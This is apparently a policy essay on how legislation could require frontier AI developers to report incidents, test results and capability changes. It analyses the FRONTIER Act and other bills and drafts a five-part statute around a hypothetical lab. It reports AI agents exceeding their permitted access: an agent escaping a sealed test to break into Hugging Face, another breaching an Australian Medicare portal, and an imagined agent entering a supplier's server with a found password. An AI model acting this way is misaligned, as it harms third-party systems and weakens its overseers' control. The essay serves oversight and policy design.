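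Other rules would have worked better. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an agent that escapes its enclosure and attacks another company would naturally count as lost control. If OpenAI had reason to believe on July 16 that its agents were responsible, its report would have been due on July 19, two days before its public statement. The EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cyber breaches would probably apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, but it is less clear whether it would apply to the unreleased model.

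The bill that fits best is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a few weeks before the break-in. It covers a model that tries to obtain "unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". It exempts tests only if the test alone elicited the behavior, the tester designed it to do so, the model was not in production use, and the behavior did not suggest that the model would act the same way in production. The bill also covers near misses, in which only luck or a third party's conduct prevented serious harm. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill as still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

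Legislators responded quickly to the break-in. On July 23, Moran and Representative Ted Lieu unveiled a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model shut down or slowed and would require incident reports, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). By August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

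### The Medicare portal, June 2026

Arnold and Llerena predicted in July that the Hugging Face break-in was unlikely to be isolated, and another breach had already happened. In June an OpenAI agent had breached a portal holding Australian Medicare data, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Congress spent the summer debating only the Hugging Face break-in. The magazine Information Age covered the consequences of the Medicare breach in November 2026, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

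The Medicare breach had minor effects, so it falls outside the state-law categories that require harm, and nothing public suggests that it met the deception test. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover an agent that sought unauthorized access. The FRONTIER Act would cover the breach if the agent had escaped its operators' control, but it is less clear whether the act would cover an agent that carries out a task too aggressively while its operators can still stop it.

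None of these rules would have required anyone to notify Australia. The American reports go to American officials, and neither federal bill requires the developer or the Commerce Department to warn the owner of the system the agent attacked. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU AI Act at least lets the Commission share information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements. American health privacy rules offer a simpler model. A hospital that loses patient records must tell the patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach on June 30, a similar rule would have required it to tell the Australian government by August 29.

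The answer changes if the company itself found out only in September. Every deadline in the table runs from discovery or belief, so a developer that does not review what its agents have done has nothing to report. A rule on reporting incidents therefore also needs to require developers to keep their agents' logs and check them on a fixed schedule, just as a rule on reporting test results needs to require testing.

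### A report of material capability change

Both breaches involved an ability as well as an accident. Officials might have wanted to know that OpenAI had agents able to escape a sealed test even if none had yet done so. A "material capability change" duty modeled on Form 8-K could read:

"A frontier developer shall confidentially notify the agency within four business days of determining that any model it holds, released or not, has gained an ability that a reasonable official responsible for public safety would consider important. The developer shall make that determination without unreasonable delay."

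The probability test from *Basic* would apply to AI labs, with harm to the public in place of harm to the share price. In the example above, the agency would weigh $1 billion of expected damage, and a large company would file the same report as a small one. The "total mix" would be what the agency already knew, so a lab would not have to report an ability that every public model had shown for a year.

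Parts of the AI Incident Reporting Act come close to this. It requires reports of abilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, or help unskilled people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also covers AI that can speed up AI research, but only if a model has shown this ability "when unprompted". Read literally, that would exclude a model that did the research because an engineer told it to, which is how labs use models. Like the duty to report evidence of chemical risk to the EPA, the bill relies on the company to interpret its own evidence, but it sets a firm seven-day limit.

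Companies will object that the standard is vague, because judges have had fifty years to work out what investors care about, but no court has considered what a reasonable safety official would find important. Form 8-K, however, never depended on materiality alone. A drafter could list some changes that always count, such as a model crossing a threshold in the lab's own safety framework or taking over a hardened test network without help, and keep the general standard for the rest. The agency could also publish examples of unreasonable delay, as the SEC did.

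Securities law punishes bad judgments about what is material in a way AI law could not, which is a serious objection to a similar reporting duty for AI labs. When a company hides bad news, the share price falls once the news comes out, and investors who bought at the higher price can sue. They have a date, a measurable loss and lawyers willing to take the case. A lab that wrongly decides a gain in hacking ability was immaterial faces nothing comparable. Officials can partly make up for this when a model is released. If it launches in March with a striking new ability, they can demand the January test results and see who decided not to report them. That check would miss models that stay inside the lab, so the duty would need outside evaluators or protected whistleblowers to work there.

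Unlike a merger, a gain in AI capability can be gradual. A lab that compares each saved copy of a model with last week's may never see a material change, even if the model improves greatly over a quarter. The SEC proposed that companies add up immaterial incidents, but dropped the idea after comments. AI developers should still count cumulative change by measuring from the last version they reported, so that small gains eventually require a new report.

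A reporting rule could also bring in too many reports. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had reported a new cyber incident on Form 8-K since April 2024. Only 15 used Item 1.05. The other 26 used the voluntary item, partly because SEC staff had asked companies in May 2024 to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found material. Companies unsure of a standard tend to report anyway. But with perhaps a dozen frontier developers, an agency could read every report, and a separate channel for doubtful cases would keep the important ones visible.

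Lawyers will also worry that a report creates evidence against the developer. Moran's bill would bar the use of a report in civil or criminal cases against the developer, and would stop governments from using its contents to regulate the company or bring enforcement actions. Officials could still act to prevent a danger to the public, and could penalize a failure to report by up to $2 million a day. These protections should make reports franker, but it is hard to separate regulating a developer from preventing a danger. An agency that ordered a lab to restrict a model after reading its report could expect a lawsuit over which of the two it was doing.

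### Fixing the date of the decision

| Test | Form 8-K | AI incident report | Material capability change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can drafters define the event? | Yes for listed events, loosely for "material" ones | Partly; "loss of control" is unsettled | Only with a list of examples |
| Can the company tell when it happens? | Mostly | Yes, if it checks its agents' logs | Only if it tests |
| Does the report come in time? | Days after the decision, which may come late | After the event, though sometimes before worse ones | Often before release, if the lab decides promptly |
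| Is it hard to avoid? | Fairly, because investors sue | No where the law requires serious harm | No, unless the law dates the decision |
| Are useless reports few? | Not always | Yes | Probably, with few developers |
| Can an outsider check? | Yes, from prices and lawsuits | Often, since victims may notice | Rarely before release |

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much a report's deadline can depend on which finding counts as the determination. If the "cannot rule out" finding of August 6 counted, a report due within four business days would have been due on August 12. If only the confirmation on September 1 counted, the deadline would have been September 8, because of Labor Day. The "reasonable belief" standard in the federal bills falls somewhere between the two, because a lab can be unable to rule something out without believing it.

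A drafter can limit delay by tying the decision to dates the lab does not choose. The rule could require the lab to record a yes or no within ten days of each scheduled evaluation and of any incident in which a model did something its developer had not expected. The second requirement would have given OpenAI until July 26 at the latest to decide whether the Hugging Face break-in revealed a material new ability, even if the break-in itself did not qualify as a critical safety incident.

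## Writing the rule: one lab, six triggers

Dunmore is an imaginary lab that spends $3.65 billion a year on AI, or $10 million a day. On day 0 it starts training a model, D4, on 100,000 H100-class chips, and the run passes 10^26 operations on day 29. Reinforcement learning continues until day 70. On day 75 testers find that D4 can take over a hardened computer network without human help, which puts it over the cyber threshold in Dunmore's safety framework. From day 80, D4 writes code and training tasks for its successor, D5. On day 100 an agent built on D4, working overnight unsupervised, finds a password and uses it to enter a supplier's server. The intrusion hurts nobody and costs little. Dunmore releases D4 on day 130.

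The table applies one rule of each kind to these events, with clocks close to those in existing laws and bills.

| Trigger | Rule | Report due | What the report could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | Yearly registration of the company | Before day 0 | Who owns Dunmore and whom to call; nothing about D4 |
| Start of work | Notice of a run expected to pass 10^26 | Day 0 | Number of chips, planned operations, likely end date |
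| Test result | 72 hours from the finding | Day 78 | D4 can take over a hardened network; attempts, tools and cost |
| First use | Filing before D4 works on D5 | Day 80 | Test results, D4's access to company systems, safeguards |
| Material event | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Day 103 | What the agent did, which supplier it reached, how Dunmore stopped it |
| Release | Public report at launch | Day 130 | Intended uses, restrictions, a summary of the risk assessment |

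The first two reports would arrive early, but they could describe almost any large model. Officials would first read about hacking on day 78. If the law required only a report at release, they would learn about the hacking 52 days later, after D4 had spent 50 days on D5.

The first-use rule is harder to time than it looks in the table. A 30-day wait like the FDA's would put the filing on day 50, when D4 was still in reinforcement learning and had not yet shown the ability that matters. If the filing also had to include test results, as a drug sponsor's must, Dunmore could not file until day 75 and D4 could not start work on D5 until day 105.

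Under California's present law, officials might learn even less. Dunmore would probably not have to report the intrusion. If day 0 were February 1, its quarterly risk summaries would be due on day 58, before D4 was finished, and on day 149, after the release.

### Two harder cases

Suppose D4 is now on sale, and Dunmore gives it better tools and another 3 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. The extra training takes the cluster less than a day and adds about 1 percent to the compute D4 has already used. The new version can attack industrial control systems, which the old one could not.

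In a second case, Dunmore never releases D4. Delaney and colleagues think companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because the models would help competitors too. Developers have already kept models in-house for long periods. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it.

| Trigger | Cheap improvement | Model never released |
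|---|---|---|
| Holding | No report until the yearly renewal | As before |
| Start of work | No report, because D4's total passed 10^26 long ago | Day 0 |
| Test result | Only if Dunmore tests D4 again | Day 78 |
| First use | No report unless D4's access widens | Day 80 |
| Material event | Only if something goes wrong | Day 103 |
| Release | Doubtful; depends on how the law defines a modified model | None |

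The low-compute improvement might not set off any of the triggers. A duty to report test results would cover it only if the law also required Dunmore to repeat its tests on a schedule. Lowering the compute threshold would not help much, because a threshold low enough to cover a 1 percent addition would flood officials with notices.

In the second case, five reports would arrive as before, but no more would follow. From day 103 on, officials would be relying on an old description of a model that Dunmore kept changing. State law would add little. Kwon and Casper note that New York's RAISE Act registers developers but not their internal systems, and does not define which changes to a system require a new disclosure between quarterly summaries.

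### What each clock costs

If the time horizons of the best models double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, then over d days they grow by a factor of

2^(d/110)

The table starts from the 27 hours that METR reported for the best public models in November 2026.

| Delay | Growth | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 1.02 | 27.5 hours |
| 15 days | 1.1 | 30 hours |
| 30 days | 1.2 | 33 hours |
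| 60 days | 1.5 | 39 hours |
| 90 days | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| 180 days | 3.1 | 84 hours |
| 18 months | 32 | 864 hours |

These are averages for the whole field. A single lab's models improve in jumps, so they might not improve at all during one 30-day reporting window and might double in capability during the next. The averages are still good enough for comparing reporting clocks. Cutting an incident deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors did, means about 8 percent less growth before the report is due, so the shorter deadline has to be justified by containing the damage and warning victims. Quarterly reporting is a more serious problem, because the frontier may nearly double between reports.

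The last two rows are about the laws themselves. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days after enactment to write the main rules, and time horizons would triple in that time. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay in most of the SAFE AI Act its biggest problem. On the present trend, time horizons would grow more during that delay than during all the bill's reporting deadlines combined.

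Companies can use the same table to estimate how far a waiting period would set them back. A lab that could not use its new model for research for 60 days might fall behind a rival with no wait, but by less than the full factor of 1.5, because its staff and older models would keep working.

### A draft duty in five parts

A short statute could combine the triggers as follows.

1. **Register.** A company must register with the Office if it spent $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, expects to this year, or plans a training run above 10^26 operations. It renews every January and lists each frontier model that it is training or using, with the tests it has run on each.
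2. **Give notice of large runs.** A registered company must notify the Office within one day of committing chips to a run that it expects to pass 10^26 operations, or within one day after the total for a model and its ancestors passes 10^25, whichever comes first.
3. **Report before first high-access use.** At least 14 days before a new frontier model can change the company's code, start jobs on its chips, or produce training data or tests for another model, the company must file its test results, the planned access and the safeguards. A sealed test does not count as use. Later versions need only an amendment, which the company files before it widens access. If a model meets a listed threshold after the filing, the 14 days start again.
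4. **Report threshold results.** The company must test each frontier model before that first use, and every month while it is in use, with at least the tools and number of attempts that the Office prescribes. It must report within 72 hours of finding that it cannot rule out that a model meets a threshold on the Office's list. A model that the company has not tested counts as over the threshold.
5. **Report incidents.** The company must keep logs of what its models do and review them every week. Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a model has gone beyond its permitted access, or that someone has stolen its weights, the company must tell the Office and the owner of any system involved. If lives are in danger, it has 24 hours.

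The register uses a spending test, following Ball and Ramakrishnan, and the 10^26 alternative covers a newcomer that trains one very large model on a smaller budget. It has no revenue test, so a well-funded lab without customers must register. Because the wording is "expects to", the company's own budget is the evidence.

The second part sets a lower threshold of 10^25 in case a lab says it never planned a large run. D4 would reach that threshold on day 3. The threshold applies only to registered companies, so it exempts the universities and small firms that might reach 10^25 in the next few years.

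The third part borrows from the "privileged tasks" that Charnock and colleagues list, but makes the duty depend on access, which a company grants on a particular day and records. Companies should also have to state how much of the work on their next model is done by AI. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described in October a framework meant to obtain this information.

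This is the only part with a waiting period, so it is closer to permission than to notice. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve the next, and the expected growth over 14 days is 9 percent. Dunmore would have to file on day 75, once it had the test result, and D4 could start work on D5 on day 89 instead of day 80. Sixty days would give officials far more time, but it would also put a much greater burden on companies and give them a much stronger incentive to call everything a test. The wait is useful only if officials can act during it. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes a suitable power in the SAFE AI Act, "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

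The fourth part uses OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard so that the reporting clock starts early. The monthly tests are meant to catch cheap improvements, which they would find after about 15 days on average, with growth by a factor of 1.1 in the meantime. The list should include concrete feats, such as taking over a hardened network unaided, at levels well below the danger line.

Incidents need a higher standard. A lab can seldom rule out that one of its thousands of agents did something improper last night, and a supplier that received warnings every day would soon stop reading them. Requiring "reasonable belief" avoids daily warnings, and the weekly review of logs should turn up incidents that nobody noticed at the time. The draft also describes what the model did instead of using terms like "critical" and "loss of control", which can take years to define. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute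 for Security and Technology, a think tank, gives an example in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable one.

The draft does not require a report at release because existing law in California and the European Union already does, and because the Office would have heard from Dunmore at least five times by day 130.

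### How an outsider would check

California's law relies heavily on trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Each part of the draft rule needs its own kind of evidence.

Spending is the easiest to check, because investors, auditors and chip suppliers all keep records of it. If Dunmore rented the chips for a large run, an inspector could ask the cloud company for its invoices, which would show 100,000 chips for 70 days, or 168 million chip-hours, with a start date. If Dunmore owned the cluster, the inspector could use chip purchases and electricity bills, since that many chips draw very roughly 150 megawatts. These records would show that the machines were busy but not what they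 were doing, because serving customers also uses power. To learn that, the inspector would need the company's own job logs.

Only someone inside the company can check when D4 first got access to the company's code. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The chief executives of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments. GovAI wants them to start with three areas: how the company monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls the agents have, and whether the models behave as intended. The review of permissions and controls would produce the evidence for the first-use rule. None of the three covers what the model can do, so a drafter should add a capability test. GovAI also asks for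 clear ways to escalate urgent findings and for detailed reports at least quarterly. Quarterly reports are too slow for a threshold result, so the draft should let evaluators call the Office directly, without the company's consent.

Auditors visit less often and see less. Under the July bill, a large developer would hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Khan notes that a similar audit proposed by OpenAI would test whether a lab follows its own framework, but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions fair. The remedy is to file an unredacted copy with the regulator.

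The July bill takes a better approach to the outside bodies that would assess the very largest developers. Officials would have to revoke an assessor's license if models it verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. An assessor with doubts about D4 would therefore have a strong reason to put them in writing. Dunmore's spending, almost $11 billion over 36 months, would place it among the very largest developers if its revenue also passed $5 billion.

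Whistleblowers are another source of evidence. Kwon and Casper found no protection for them in the RAISE Act as it stood in January 2026, and California's protections leave out contractors. A federal law should cover employees and contractors and let them report directly to the Office, because an engineer who has seen a bad test result cannot be expected to know which agency has jurisdiction.

Penalties should grow with the delay and with the size of the company. The June draft of the federal bill set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Dunmore spends that much every two and a half hours. If the fine were 10 percent of daily spending for each day of delay, Dunmore would owe $1 million a day, or $52 million for withholding its test result from day 78 until the release on day 130. A manager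 would have to weigh that amount against the value of keeping quiet.

### An office that can read the reports

Dunmore would make five filings in its 130 days, or about 14 a year. A dozen similar companies would send about 170 a year, a little over three a week, and twice that if their lawyers were cautious. Ten people could read them, but acting on them is harder. The Office would need testers who could repeat a hacking evaluation, staff on call at night, and security specialists who could tell a hospital or a power company what to fix without revealing how the attack worked. Khan warns that clearances and the sharing of classified information may prove harder than gathering the intelligence.

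The July text of the FRONTIER Act assigns the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but does very little to create the job. The position is established only by a line in the definitions, which says that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the holder. Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one would not need Senate confirmation. The bill authorizes no funding, gives no special power to hire experts, and allows only narrow fees. Yet within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, write the rules for licensing outside assessors, define a substantial modification, and set up a confidential channel for incident reports. Representative Trahan has since revised the bill, and the first thing to check in the newest version is whether it includes an appropriation.

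The more generous June draft would have given the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, and authorized $100 million a year for three years. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, shows that the center could also have paid technical experts above the normal federal scale. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill to write the center into law and fund it.

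The 14-day wait in the draft would be nearly useless if the office had no staff. Khan sees the same weakness in OpenAI's proposal, which requires CAISI to evaluate a model before release but lets the company ship it if CAISI misses its deadline. She suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs to cover, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

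A drafter can also phase in the duties. Registration, run notices and incident reports need little more than a secure inbox and a duty officer, so they could start within weeks. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the channel California already has for incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk. The first-use filing and the monthly tests depend on a list of thresholds and a testing standard. Until the Office publishes its own, companies could use those in their safety frameworks. The SAFE AI Act phases in its measures in a worse order. It would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers almost at once but delay most of the other measures for 18 months. During that time, officials could halt a model but might have few reports to help them decide which one.

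### Burden, leaks and capture

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". Khan raises a related worry that audits and evaluations can burden any startup that tries to reach the frontier.

The draft requires little of most newcomers. A startup planning its first run above 10^26 operations would file a registration and a one-page notice. This paperwork is trivial compared with the cost of the run, which at $2 per chip-hour would be about $139 million for the first 29 days of a run like D4's. Monthly testing costs more than the paperwork, though the Office could reduce that cost by supplying the tests itself. The heaviest burden is the waiting period, which delays Dunmore's research on D5 by nine days. Some companies will think that is too much,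 and a legislature that agrees could drop the waiting period and keep the filing requirement.

Leaks are a more serious objection, because a thief could use a collection of these reports to choose which lab to rob. California's SB 53, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, limits access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. A federal law should go further and keep the most dangerous material out of the filing. On day 78, Dunmore could report that D4 can take over a hardened network, list the number of attempts and the tools, and keep the attack itself on its own servers, where cleared officials could read it. GovAI makes a similar case for embedded evaluators, who can examine sensitive systems under stronger security controls. Only the register would be public. Officials who read the rest would also need to be banned from trading AI shares, since an investor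 could make a good deal of money from the day 78 report.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Congress could have the Office publish yearly totals of threshold reports and incidents, without names, so the public could at least see the trend.

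The last objection is that large companies will shape the rule to suit themselves. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. It calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says the bill might even make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Capture can also happen later. Khan observes that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which here would be the companies it measures.

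Procedure would protect against this better than rigid thresholds, which would be out of date within months. The statute should fix the first list of thresholds, and the Office should be able to raise or lower them only after publishing a proposal, taking public comments and giving reasons. Higher pay helps too, since an office that cannot hire good testers will borrow its methods from the labs. Congress should also leave the states free to require more. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call their bill "a floor – not a ceiling". If the federal office were too lenient with Dunmore, California could still demand its own report, though Dunmore would then have to fill in two sets of forms.
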